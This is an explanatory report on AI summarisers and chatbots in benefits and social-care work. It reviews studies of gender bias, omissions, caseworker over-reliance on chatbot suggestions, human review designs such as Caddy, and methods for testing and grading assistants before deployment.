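The most careful measurements come from *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), a London School of Economics study. Rickman took descriptions of the care needs of 617 older people, written by social workers in one London borough between 2010 and 2020, and used Meta's Llama 3 to make a copy of each with the person's gender changed. "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith", for example, while the needs stayed the same. Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. The models were Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both released in 2024, and BART and T5, both from 2019.

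Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women. The older models showed some, and Gemma showed the most.

| Term in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |

The gaps in health terms are modest, about 5% for physical health and 8% for mental health, but they can hide large differences in single cases. One man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's version mentioned only "subsequent health complications". In another pair, the man with dementia was described as "unable to meet his needs at home", while the woman's summary said she "requires assistance". Benefit rules can give different awards for these descriptions. Under PIP, a person who needs assistance to cook a simple meal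 scores 4 points, and one who cannot prepare and cook food at all scores 8. Rickman did not test whether the wording changed any decision about care, and nobody has tested it for benefits.

Rickman also checked whether any of 54 medical terms appeared in a summary but not in the original, and found 18 cases. The paper compares these with 1.6 million "opportunities", which makes invention look rarer than it is, because most of the terms were unlikely to come up in most files. A fairer rate is one case in about 1,600 summaries. The search would also have missed invented events, dates or remarks. Still, 18 cases are far too few to explain the differences between men and women, so Gemma must mostly have been leaving out details about women or stating them vaguely.

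The study did not set out to measure how much each model left out overall. Llama 3 used 13,696 physical health terms for women, fewer than Gemma did. It may just have written shorter summaries, but a model that treats men and women alike can still omit a lot about both.

The original texts were 200 to 500 words long, a tiny fraction of the length of a large disability file, and the models are now old. The method matters more than the scores, because an agency could run the same paired test on any model it plans to use, and swap ethnicity or first language as well as gender. Reviewing summaries one at a time is a poor way to find this kind of bias, because it shows only when a woman's summary is compared with the one a man would have got. Parker warns that slight but persistent bias may be harder for a social worker to spot than a plain mistake.

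Before a model can summarise a long file, it has to find what matters in it. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, tested something close to this step with a large child welfare agency in Canada. They used BERTopic, which sorts texts by topic, and Llama 3.1 to identify case notes about the goals in a family's service plan. They also labelled a set of notes by hand to check the model. The tools did not write summaries for caseworkers.

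The tools could help show whether a case was progressing or had strayed from its plan. But they missed developments that take social work training to recognise, and staff would most have wanted help with those. A summariser for benefit claims might have the same weakness. It could easily find that a claimant missed three appointments but fail to connect them with a doctor's letter about her depression.

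### What the British benefits department has tried

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, has published one large evaluation of a tool that writes summaries. From October 2024 to March 2025, it gave 3,549 staff licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and similar programs. Staff used it mainly to summarise documents and meetings, draft emails and look up internal information. DWP (2026) surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 other staff, and estimated from their answers that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. Of the users surveyed, 73% said the quality of their work had improved.

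We can infer little from this about how accurate summaries of claims would be. All the participants worked in central offices, and frontline staff, such as those in jobcentres, had no access. Licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and DWP took no measurements before the trial. It adjusted for differences between staff, such as their job role and how keen they were on AI, but accepts that some bias may remain.

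The larger problem is that every result relies on what staff reported. Copilot could have left out important details without staff noticing and still scored well for time saved and quality. The evaluation does not cover the free version of Copilot that DWP gave all its staff in April 2025, which had no access to the department's own data.

DWP also built prototypes closer to claims work. One, Aigent, was meant to speed up PIP claims by summarising evidence to include in decision letters, according to Toth (2025) in *AI use for welfare system in doubt as scale of DWP setbacks*. Another, a-cubed, was for work coaches, the jobcentre staff who advise and monitor claimants.

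Accounts of what a-cubed did differ. *Automated welfare embraces generative AI*, by Dent, quotes a LinkedIn post by a DWP employee who had seen a demonstration. The employee wrote that a-cubed would summarise "historical notes and journal messages" about a claimant as well as answer questions from guidance. Big Issue, a British magazine, describes only a search through thousands of pieces of guidance. Toth mentions only quick access to advice, and *DWP AI*, a later post on the blog that carried Dent's piece, refers to summaries of regulations and policy. The claim that a-cubed would summarise claimants' histories therefore rests on one employee's post. It may be true of the version in the demonstration, but the post does not show that DWP ever tried the feature on real claims.

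By January 2025 DWP had dropped both prototypes. A government spokesperson told Toth that such projects are deliberately short and that their lessons can be used later. DWP does not seem to have published accuracy results for either prototype. In October 2026 the National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* recommended that the department share lessons more consistently among its teams, including lessons from projects it did not take forward. Neither a-cubed nor Aigent was among the six innovations the auditors examined.

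### Links, originals and signatures

A tool outside the benefits system shows how far links to sources can help. The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults in most of the UK. Its new assistant summarises the evidence in each case that employers and others refer through its online portal, and cites the source document for every point. Illingworth (2026) reports in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* that about 16 caseworkers use it on roughly 1,200 cases a month. DBS tested it on made-up data, 15 redacted cases and about 140 real ones, but has published no accuracy figure.

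Citations make invented details easier to find, but they help much less with omissions. Illingworth points out that the software might never retrieve a crucial page, and the summary could still pass the automated checks, with every citation leading to the right place. DBS also requires caseworkers to review the source material, which would reveal the omission if they do it thoroughly. An agency could make this review easier by listing the pages the summary did not use, so that caseworkers know where to look first.

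Agencies also need to keep the original documents and the exact summary the caseworker read. If the assistant writes a new summary each time someone opens the file, the wording may change, and nobody can later establish what the caseworker saw. Labelling the summary as AI-written would warn later readers to check the originals.

A named person should sign each summary. The social work director of Dumfries and Galloway, a Scottish council, said in the CELCIS webinar that social workers there must edit every AI-written note, take ownership of it and copy it into the case system themselves, and that managers carry out further checks. The people affected also seem to care about human checks. At the same event, Jed Meers, a law lecturer at the University of York, described an experiment in which carers in England read one of three versions of a care assessment. Carers had a much lower opinion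 of the process when an AI tool wrote the summary and the text did not mention a human check.

A signature makes it clear who is responsible, but the person who signs also needs time to read. Some social workers in the Ada Lovelace study checked the tool's output so thoroughly that it saved them no time. Parker argues that employers should reserve the time saved for checking instead of treating it as an efficiency gain. In November 2026 the government published its first guidance on AI in social care in England. The guidance, which is not legally binding, covers summaries of case notes and searches of case histories, and includes principles on accountability and professional oversight. The main result ministers cited with it was a 63% fall in administrative time in a pilot in Swindon, according to News Anyway's *Government publishes first AI guidance for children's and adult social care*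 (2026).

### Seeing and correcting the record

Britain's data protection law, the UK GDPR, generally entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. They can have inaccurate data corrected and, where the purpose of the record calls for it, incomplete data completed. The claimant in the PIP example could therefore ask DWP to add the sentence about her bad days. DWP would normally also have to tell any other organisation it had given the summary to about the addition. In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 lets citizens and permanent residents ask a federal agency to amend a record that is inaccurate or incomplete.

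To use these rights, a claimant has to know or suspect that a summary exists. DWP has a tool that scans incoming letters for signs that a claimant is vulnerable. In an internal assessment that Toth quotes, the department wrote that people whose letters it scans "do not need to know about their involvement". If DWP took the same view of summaries, few claimants would ask for one.

It would be better to send the claimant the summary before making the decision. She knows how far she can walk on a bad day, and would probably see at once that the 15 metres are missing. Similarly, when DBS is minded to bar someone, it sends them the information it is relying on and gives them eight weeks to respond. A benefits agency could use a shorter period so that checking the summary does not hold up payment, and could help people who find it hard to read or reply.

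Correcting a summary after the decision is harder. The agency has to trace and correct any later summaries that repeated the mistake. Correcting the file also does not automatically change the award, so the claimant may still have to ask for a new decision, and the time limit for doing so may have passed before she learns of the error.

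## Do staff notice when the assistant is wrong?

Claimants may discover an error too late to undo it, so it matters whether staff catch it first. Agencies and charities that introduce an assistant usually promise that a person will check what it writes. The best test of that promise so far is a randomised experiment with American caseworkers, who did much better with an assistant than without one but were bad at telling its right answers from wrong ones.

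### An experiment with 125 caseworkers

In *LLMs in social services* (2026), Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues recruited 125 caseworkers from charities in the Los Angeles area. These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but don't decide claims, and they averaged about four years' experience. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the American food assistance scheme. To make the questions hard, the researchers based them on mistakes that quality checks had found in real SNAP cases. Two experts confirmed the correct answer to each question.

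The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work without help and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. Language models had written the suggestions in advance. Experts had helped pick the most helpful correct suggestion for each question and, for some questions, the most plausible wrong one. This let the researchers set each caseworker's chatbot to one of ten levels of accuracy, from 53% (21 wrong suggestions out of 45) to 100%.

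Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% of the questions right, compared with the 20% to 25% expected from guessing. Those with a low-quality chatbot (53% to 73% accurate) scored 57%, those with a medium-quality one (80% to 93%) scored 73%, and those with a high-quality one (96% to 100%) scored 76%. Even the low-quality chatbot helped on average, but scores rose little between the medium- and high-quality ones. Caseworkers with the high-quality chatbot would have scored at least 96% by copying every suggestion.

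To isolate the effect of a single suggestion, the researchers compared answers to the 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion. They classed each question as easy or hard based on how well the unaided group answered it.

| Questions | Right with no suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion | Right after a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 30% | 85% |
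| Medium (11) | 54% | 22% | 79% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 13% | 68% |
| All (35) | 38% | 19% | 73% |

### Following wrong answers and ignoring right ones

Over-reliance means following an assistant when it is wrong, and it is clearest on the easy questions. Three-quarters of caseworkers could answer these alone, but only 30% got them right after a wrong suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues describe this as a fall of about two-thirds, but the figures in the table show a fall of 60%. The result is based on only four questions.

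The results from another small set of four questions are worrying for benefits work, because the right answers depended on the client's circumstances, such as age or disability. Caseworkers got 33% of these questions right unaided and 7% after a wrong suggestion.

Under-reliance means ignoring an assistant when it is right. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored 65%, compared with 22% for those without help. They still got about a third of these questions wrong, even though the correct answer was on the screen.

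These two faults probably have the same cause, as caseworkers could not judge the chatbot's quality. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, close to zero. On average, caseworkers reported using about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. Those who had followed earlier suggestions tended to follow the next one too. Years of experience made little difference.

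Suppose a chatbot makes 100 suggestions on questions like the 35 in the table, and 85 of them are right. At the average rates, caseworkers would answer correctly after 62 of the right suggestions and reject or misapply the other 23. They would catch 3 of the 15 wrong suggestions and let 12 through. In total they would answer 65 questions correctly, compared with 38 if they worked alone and 85 if they copied the chatbot.

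The balance also depends on how hard the questions are. On hard questions, a correct suggestion raises caseworkers' scores by about 45 percentage points and a wrong one lowers them by only 9, so a chatbot that was right just one time in five would still raise the average score. On easy questions, a correct suggestion raises scores by 10 points and a wrong one lowers them by 45, so caseworkers would do better without the chatbot unless it were right more than about 81% of the time. Most chatbots will be more accurate than that on easy questions, but an agency should check that its own is.

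Gosciak and colleagues conclude that, as chatbots improve, unused correct suggestions are "the much larger problem". They are right if we count mistakes, but following a wrong suggestion does more harm to a client than ignoring a correct one. A caseworker who ignores a correct suggestion usually gives the answer she would have given anyway, so her client is no worse off than without the chatbot. If she drops her own correct answer for a wrong suggestion, she harms a client who would otherwise have been fine.

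### How far the results apply

The researchers asked the caseworkers not to use Google or other tools, and the suggestions contained no citations. The experiment therefore shows how well people spot an error by reading an answer, but not how well they would find one by looking up the rule. In a real office they could look it up, though many might not bother. Of the participants, 43% said they consulted policy manuals once a month or less, while 45% said they used Google more than once a day.

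The multiple-choice format also makes the task simpler than real work. Each option is either right or wrong, so the test can't show whether caseworkers notice an answer that is true but leaves out a deadline or an income limit. The format makes chatbots look more accurate, too. When the researchers gave a real chatbot 89 of the questions, it got 85% right in multiple-choice form and 76% when it had to answer in its own words.

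Because experts helped select the most plausible wrong suggestions, caseworkers may have followed them more often than they would follow a chatbot's ordinary mistakes. On the other hand, participants knew they were taking a test and had no client waiting, which may have made them more careful than usual. Even so, 37% failed a question that checked whether they were reading carefully. The researchers kept these participants in the main results, reasoning that caseworkers are often distracted at work too. Their scores did not differ significantly from everyone else's.

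Agency officials might catch more errors than charity caseworkers, because officials specialise and get more training, while caseworkers may cover a dozen or more programmes. But the questions came from mistakes that officials had made in real cases, which suggests that specialists also find these rules difficult.

### A pilot in real offices

The real chatbot in that comparison came from Nava, an American company that builds technology for public services. It answers from vetted sources and cites them. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, submitting an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week. Use declined over time, but it declined least at sites where staff took an active part in training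 and managers kept encouraging them.

Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) reports that some caseworkers stopped using the chatbot. Some checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot it existed, or felt they already knew the answer. Others wanted details of local shelters, which it did not have. Others were afraid of passing on outdated rules and wanted every answer to show when its source was last updated. This last group had a good reason to hold back, so low use is not always under-reliance.

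Caseworkers who used the chatbot said they trusted it more than a Google search because every answer showed its sources. Citations help caseworkers who open them, but they may also lead others to trust answers they haven't checked. Gosciak and colleagues cite earlier research in which citations increased people's trust, and are now studying whether citations make caseworkers more accurate.

Chen and colleagues also report that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%. This figure comes from the experiment, not the pilot. Caseworkers there scored 49% without suggestions and 70% with them. That gain of 21 percentage points is about 43% of 49, so the relative improvement is roughly 40%. Readers who see only the relative figure could easily mistake it for a gain of 40 percentage points, from 49% to 89%.

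The average also depends on which chatbots the researchers chose to simulate. More than half of the caseworkers who saw suggestions had a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate, which is better than Nava's chatbot. The gain was 24 points with a medium-quality chatbot and only 8 with a low-quality one. Nava's chatbot scored 76% on free-text questions, between those two bands.

### The policy tool at the US Social Security Administration

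The staff policy tool at the US Social Security Administration (SSA) works much like Nava's chatbot and links its answers to the policy behind them. In a June 2026 speech reported by MeriTalk, the agency's AI chief, Brian Peltier, said that before the tool arrived, employees often struggled to find guidance in old systems and sometimes turned to Google. A tool that leads staff to the exact page improves on that, even if they use it only as a search engine.

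Peltier said use of SSA's policy tool had "exploded", but the report of the speech does not include an accuracy rate or how often employees open the links. Heavy use does not show that the tool is accurate or that staff check its answers, since caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment agreed with bad chatbots about as often as with good ones. Peltier also said that agencies using agentic AI must keep testing it and sampling its output after launch. If SSA did the same for its policy tool and had experts grade the sample, it could publish an accuracy rate.

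Agency Support Companion, the general chatbot that SSA gave employees in April 2025, is a separate tool. According to Government Executive, an internal document said the agency had not tested it on questions specific to SSA. The document told employees to check the chatbot's responses, and they had to watch a four-minute video before using it. The agency was also planning to cut 7,000 jobs. Jack Smalligan of the Urban Institute warned at the time that staff cuts could push SSA into deploying AI tools before testing them properly. Cuts also leave the remaining employees with less time to check the chatbot's responses.

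### Who takes the blame

An instruction to validate every answer can protect the agency more than the claimant. A caseworker who takes 40 calls a day might skip the source check that the agency's guidance requires and pass on the assistant's wrong answer about a savings limit. An inquiry could then blame her without considering whether she had time to check, or whether anyone had measured how often the assistant was wrong.

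In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish examined well-known accidents involving automated systems and found that responsibility could fall on a person who had little control over what the system did. She calls this person's position a "moral crumple zone" because the person absorbs the blame and largely shields the technology and the institution behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

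Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, makes a similar criticism of public policy. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveys 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argues that they have two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight these policies expect. Second, as a result, the policies make faulty tools look acceptable, create a false sense of security, and let agencies and suppliers shift the blame to frontline staff. Green would instead require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm is appropriate and that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether the agency could go ahead.

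Green wrote before generative assistants were common, and mainly about algorithms that feed into decisions. The Los Angeles experiment supports part of Green's argument. Caseworkers corrected few of the wrong suggestions, so an agency that relied on them to catch errors would have a false sense of security. But caseworkers with a chatbot still gave many more right answers than those without, so failed review alone isn't enough reason to reject a tool.

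The results also come from people who had no documents to consult, no colleague to ask and about 37 seconds per question. Defenders of human review can fairly argue that it might work much better in a properly designed job.

### Caddy, and a supervisor who approves each answer

Citizens Advice, a network of charities that gives free advice in England and Wales on benefits, debt and housing, has tried to do that. Its branch in Greater Manchester developed an assistant called Caddy with the British government's AI team. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes how it works. An adviser types a question about a client's problem, and Caddy drafts an answer from GOV.UK and the charity's knowledge base. The draft goes to a supervisor, who can edit it, add context, and approve or reject it. The adviser sees the answer only after this review,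 then explains it to the client.

This differs from the Los Angeles experiment in useful ways. The supervisor who reviews each answer is usually more experienced than the person asking, has links to the sources, and is not the one talking to the client. The supervisor must also press a button to approve each answer, so no draft is sent by default. *Introducing Caddy*, the builders' documentation, says the tool is for workplaces where experienced staff can verify its responses.

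The first results came from a randomised trial in six local offices. *Caddy*, the government's summary, reports that supervisors approved 80% of the drafts without changes and that the whole process took about four minutes. Stanford Law School gives the earlier waiting time as ten minutes. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that the trial covered more than 1,000 calls and that advisers with Caddy were twice as likely as a control group to say they felt confident in their advice. They were also one and a half times as likely to say they had resolved the client's problem.

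The 80% is the share of Caddy's answers that supervisors approved, though Stanford Law School takes it to be the share that were correct. Supervisors may have approved some wrong answers if they over-rely on Caddy as the caseworkers did on their chatbot, and they may have changed some correct ones if they often rewrite drafts for tone or detail. The published accounts do not mention anyone independently grading the approved answers, which would show whether they were correct.

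Supervisors still help if they stop even part of the other 20%. Many of those drafts fell short because Caddy's two sources did not cover specialised benefit or debt cases, or because the adviser's question was vague. An experienced supervisor is well placed to notice both problems.

Caddy also gives responsibility to a supervisor who can reject its drafts. British charities need accreditation to give immigration advice. Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice explains in SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025) that Caddy fits these rules because it does not advise anyone directly, and a supervisor working under the organisation's accreditation validates each response. That supervisor could still end up in a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the system's errors.

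The weak point in Caddy's review process is the supervisor's time. Citizens Advice built Caddy because it had too few experienced supervisors, but it required a supervisor to check every answer. During the pilot, some advisers asked to approve answers themselves in low-risk cases, and the team began to explore allowing this for experienced staff. It also planned a bank of vetted answers that would need no further review. Pearson called the supervisor's check "a crucial safeguard" but expected to automate responses that were consistently correct.

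Citizens Advice's original principle was that a supervisor must review every Caddy response, but the rule now seems to be looser. By September 2026, when Caddy was in more than 40 of the charity's offices and over 70 more were on the waiting list, *Building better frontline services*, a government page, said that Caddy sends responses for human checks "when needed". The page does not explain who or what decides this.

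Relaxing the check somewhat is reasonable, because a supervisor who has approved the same answer fifty times adds little by approving it again. But letting experienced advisers approve simple answers may be risky, because in the Los Angeles results experience made little difference and wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions. It would be safer to waive the check for specific answers that an expert has already verified, and to restore it whenever the rule behind an answer changes.

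### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer first needs enough time to open the source and compare it with the answer. If that takes three minutes, one supervisor can check at most 20 answers an hour, with no breaks and no difficult cases. An agency that expects 200 questions an hour would need ten supervisors, or a defensible rule for which answers go unchecked. Managers often skip this calculation. Green says in Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025) that human overseers are frequently "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Estimates of time saved are also misleading if they leave out the time spent checking, since an agency can always make a tool look faster by having people check less.

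Training should include practice at finding errors. A short video with the instruction "validate the output" doesn't show staff how to do it, and the experiment suggests that they can't rely on a general sense of whether a tool is good. Trainers could give staff a mixture of right and wrong answers from the actual assistant, including some that omit a decisive condition, and then show them which errors they missed. Gosciak and colleagues did not test such training, so an agency would have to measure whether it helps.

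The design of the tool offers no easy substitutes either. General warnings that a chatbot can be wrong have had limited success in earlier studies, and Gosciak and colleagues point out that such warnings may also make people distrust correct answers. Confidence scores help little when the person and the model tend to make the same mistakes. Quoting the exact policy text looks more promising because staff can check the answer against it, but only if they have time to read it. The researchers suggest that caseworkers perhaps should not use a chatbot for the most consequential questions, such as whether someone is eligible at all.

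Reviewers need the authority to disagree with the assistant. Chichet argues in *AI in UK Public Services* that human oversight must have resources, training and documentation, and must be able to depart from the system's output. A reviewer should be able to reject an answer, ask the claimant for a missing fact or pass the question to a specialist, without a penalty for taking longer. Her corrections should also go to someone who can fix the assistant. Otherwise she will keep correcting the same mistake while busier or less careful colleagues pass it on.

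## What testing should come before wide use?

Caseworkers in Los Angeles let through most of a chatbot's wrong suggestions, so an agency cannot rely on users to catch a tool's errors. Before release, the agency has to decide which errors it cannot accept, test the assistant with realistic questions, have rule experts grade the answers, watch real users, and compare the results with the existing service. It can then release the tool to gradually larger groups, and test again whenever the model, the guidance or the law changes. GOV.UK Chat went through much of this process. The comparison with the existing service is probably the hardest step to arrange, but a trial in Colorado shows how badly an agency could misjudge a tool without it.

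### Deciding what counts as a serious error

Testing starts with a written scope that states which benefits and places the assistant covers, who may use it, and whether it may apply a rule to one person's facts. Without one, graders cannot tell whether a refusal is correct.

The agency should also define serious errors before it sees any results, because a team that has spent two years on a tool will be tempted to call an awkward error minor. For benefits, it could count an answer as a serious error if acting on it would lead someone to miss a deadline, lose a payment or take money they would have to repay. The false answer about the Tax-Free Childcare income limit meets this definition.

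The British public sector has a shared testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, which calls for teams to record targets, such as a maximum acceptable error rate, at the planning stage. The amount of testing depends on the possible harm, and outside audits are an option for the riskiest systems. According to CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), a community of testers from across government developed the framework and published a trial version in June 2025. Departments can adapt the framework and set the actual limits themselves.

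### Choosing a model

The City of Amsterdam has published a method for narrowing the choice of language model. Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026), in *From Values to Benchmarks*, asked a board of nine city experts, including AI project managers and a diversity officer, what mattered to them. They also interviewed 18 staff and surveyed 429 users of the city's internal chatbot. They used the answers to choose six criteria: factuality, honesty, social bias, energy use, cost, and openness about training data. They then tested more than 30 models in Dutch.

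"Honesty" here means the share of prompts on which a model acknowledges that it cannot or should not answer. The board added it after members said they could accept a model that failed to answer, as long as it was open about its limits. No Dutch test existed, so the team compiled 530 prompts that a model should not simply answer, for example because they contain a false premise or leave out a necessary fact. GPT-5 had the highest factuality score, 0.76, and the lowest honesty score, 0.14. The older GPT-4o scored 0.43 for honesty.

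An agency that chose on factuality alone would have picked the model most likely to guess. This matters for benefits because many questions leave out the person's savings or household. But the scores are limited because Samson and colleagues turned the models' step-by-step reasoning off or down, newer models have since appeared, and the tests did not include retrieval from official guidance. They recommend using the results to draw up a shortlist, then running tests on the actual task.

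### Building and grading the question set

Most test questions should come from real enquiries, such as call records and website searches, with personal details removed. People misspell things, ask about two problems at once and use the wrong name for a benefit, and questions written in the office rarely reflect this.

A random sample of enquiries will mostly contain common, easy questions, so the agency also needs questions from areas where it knows errors occur. Appeals, complaints and overpayments are good sources, and Gosciak and colleagues built their food assistance questions from mistakes in real cases. Pairs of questions on either side of a threshold are also useful, because an assistant that handles a salary of £90,000 correctly may fail at £100,500.

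Rule experts should write the expected answers, with the decisive points marked, before testing starts. Two experts should then separately grade the same sample of the assistant's answers. If they disagree about one answer in ten, a two-point difference between versions of the assistant means little. The agency should also keep some questions hidden from the developers, who will otherwise tune the assistant to the test.

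Experts cannot grade every answer each time developers change an assistant. The Government Digital Service (GDS) therefore runs automated tests on GOV.UK Chat between rounds of expert grading, and each new version has to improve on at least one of six criteria without getting worse on the others. *govuk-chat-evaluation*, the documentation for its testing software, describes separate tests for each component, so developers can see whether the search or the writing failed. The software can use Amazon's models to grade answers written by Anthropic's models, which is sensible because two copies of the same model may miss the same errors. Automated grades still need to be checked against expert grades on benefits questions specifically.

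### Checking explanations against formal rules

Some benefit rules are precise enough for a computer to check by logic. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) tried this on CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. They checked the reasons counties give for their decisions, not chatbot answers, but the method could be adapted to check those too.

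A language model first translates each regulation into a logical rule, such as "if gross income exceeds the limit for the household's size, the applicant is not eligible", and the system stores the rule with its legal citation. The model then translates the county's explanation into the same vocabulary, and the system adds the facts of the case. Finally, a program called a solver checks whether all these statements can be true together. If they can't, it lists a small set of rules that conflict with the explanation.

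In one case, the county ended a San Diego man's CalFresh because his monthly income of $2,678.41 was over the $2,082 limit for a household of one. The solver found no conflict between this decision and the limit. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" and kept the same explanation, the solver found the contradiction and identified the rule.

The researchers did the same with 50 appeal cases, testing each in its original and its reversed form. The solver gave the right verdict in about 98% of the tests. It was worse at identifying the rule at issue. Its scores on this task, again the harmonic mean of precision and recall, ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship.

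A reversed outcome is an easy error to detect. The test did not include explanations that omit an exception, and the solver might well accept those, because an incomplete statement need not contradict anything. Translating the rules is also difficult. The San Diego hearing record gives an income limit of $1,354 and a higher limit of $2,082 for households with a special status, and checking against the wrong one would give a misleading result. For now, the method seems best suited to catching false statements about fixed thresholds, such as the claim that Tax-Free Childcare has no upper income limit.

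### How many graded answers are enough?

A test covers only a sample of the questions people might ask, so its result is an estimate. When Canada's auditors asked the tax agency's old chatbot six questions, it got two right. The 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy rate runs from about 4% to 78%.

For larger samples, a simple formula gives the number of answers an agency needs to grade:

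n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected accuracy rate, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. Measuring a rate of 90% to within two percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0004, or about 865 graded answers. Halving the margin to one point requires four times as many.

These numbers apply to each subject separately. If GOV.UK Chat scored 90% on the 1,338 answers that GDS reviewed in the app pilot, the margin of error would be about 1.6 percentage points overall. If 200 of those answers were about benefits, the margin for benefits alone would be about 4 points.

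Serious errors need a different calculation, because a good assistant may make none during the test. If the true rate of serious errors is 1%, the chance of getting 300 answers in a row without one is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A test of 300 answers with no serious errors is therefore still consistent with a rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, the 15,000 questions people asked GOV.UK Chat in its first seven weeks would mean 150 serious errors. When a test finds no serious errors, dividing three by the number of answers tested gives the approximate upper limit on the rate, so an agency would need about 3,000 answers without a serious error to show that the rate is below one in 1,000.

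All of this assumes that the questions are a random sample and independent of each other. Fifty rewordings of one question provide much less information than 50 different questions. Full Fact also found that the same question can get different answers on different days, so testers should ask important questions several times.

### Why an average hides costly errors

An assistant that gets half of its questions about deadlines wrong can still score 90% overall if those questions make up only 2% of the test. Testers should therefore include more deadline questions than people normally ask, report the score on them separately, and weight them by their usual share when calculating the overall score.

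Testers should weight errors by the harm they cause. For example, a minor error, such as a missing phone number, could count as 1, an error that causes a wasted application as 10, and one that costs someone a payment or leaves them in debt as 100.

| | Weight | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 1 | 90 | 30 |
| Moderate errors | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Serious errors | 100 | 2 | 20 |
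| Accuracy rate | | 90% | 94% |
| Harm score | | 370 | 2,130 |

Assistant B is more accurate but does almost six times as much harm. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the agency should publish them and check whether other reasonable weights would change the result. Here, B scores worse as long as a serious error counts at least four times as much as a minor one. Unanswered questions need a weight too, or an assistant that refused every question would get a perfect score.

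### Testing with real users

Grading answers doesn't show whether people understand them or what they do next. In the web pilot of GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service gave 99 people five timed tasks each, asked 15 to keep a diary for a week, and analysed 576 survey responses. In the app pilot, it asked 144 people to judge answers delivered at different speeds. Satisfaction rose when answers came faster than the actual average of 10.7 seconds.

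User satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy. In the 2023 trial, 70% of users found the chatbot useful and 65% were satisfied, according to Government Transformation's *Government chatbot trial reveals accuracy issues*, yet GDS judged it too inaccurate for GOV.UK. After the later app pilot, which used a much more accurate version, 73% found it useful and 64% were satisfied. The later survey had only 45 responses, giving a margin of error of about 14 points, and the two groups of users were different. Still, users do not seem to have noticed much of the improvement, which is understandable because people who already knew the right answer would have had little reason to ask.

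### A controlled trial in Colorado

The best test of a generative tool against an existing benefits service comes from the unemployment insurance programme in the US state of Colorado. When someone makes a claim, an official called an adjudicator decides whether their reason for leaving the job qualifies. If the worker and the employer disagree or leave something out, the adjudicator sends them written questions, and the exchange can take weeks.

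*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for drafting these questions that the researchers worked on with the state and the US Department of Labor. One language model suggests topics, and the adjudicator chooses from them or adds her own. A second model then writes questions, which she can edit or delete. The researchers trained small versions of Meta's Llama 3 on past claims and ran them inside the state's secure system, because claimants' data could not leave it.

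Eight adjudicators then worked through 200 old claims in which the worker had quit. They used the tool in alternate weeks and were randomly assigned to start with or without it. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without, which produced 788 drafts. Six quality reviewers and managers compared 1,598 pairs of drafts and judged which draft in each pair would be better to send, without knowing who or what had written them. Some pairs included the questions the state had sent at the time, or the tool's unedited draft.

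All eight adjudicators found the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly, but only four thought it saved them time. The measured results were less favorable. In the tables below, the p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one measured if there were no real difference.

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drafting time | Baseline | 4 seconds shorter | 0.8 |
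| Questions per follow-up | 3.8 | 4.3 | 0.002 |
| Claims with a follow-up | 87% | 87% | Not given |

| Drafts that reviewers compared | Preference | Pairs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with tool against adjudicator alone | No clear preference | 750 | 0.37 |
| Tool alone against the questions really sent | 54% tool, 31% old questions, 14% equal | 90 | 0.1 |
| Adjudicator alone, in the trial, against the questions really sent | 56% adjudicator, 26% old questions | 105 | 0.001 |
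| Adjudicator with tool against tool alone | Strongly for adjudicator with tool | 202 | Below 0.001 |

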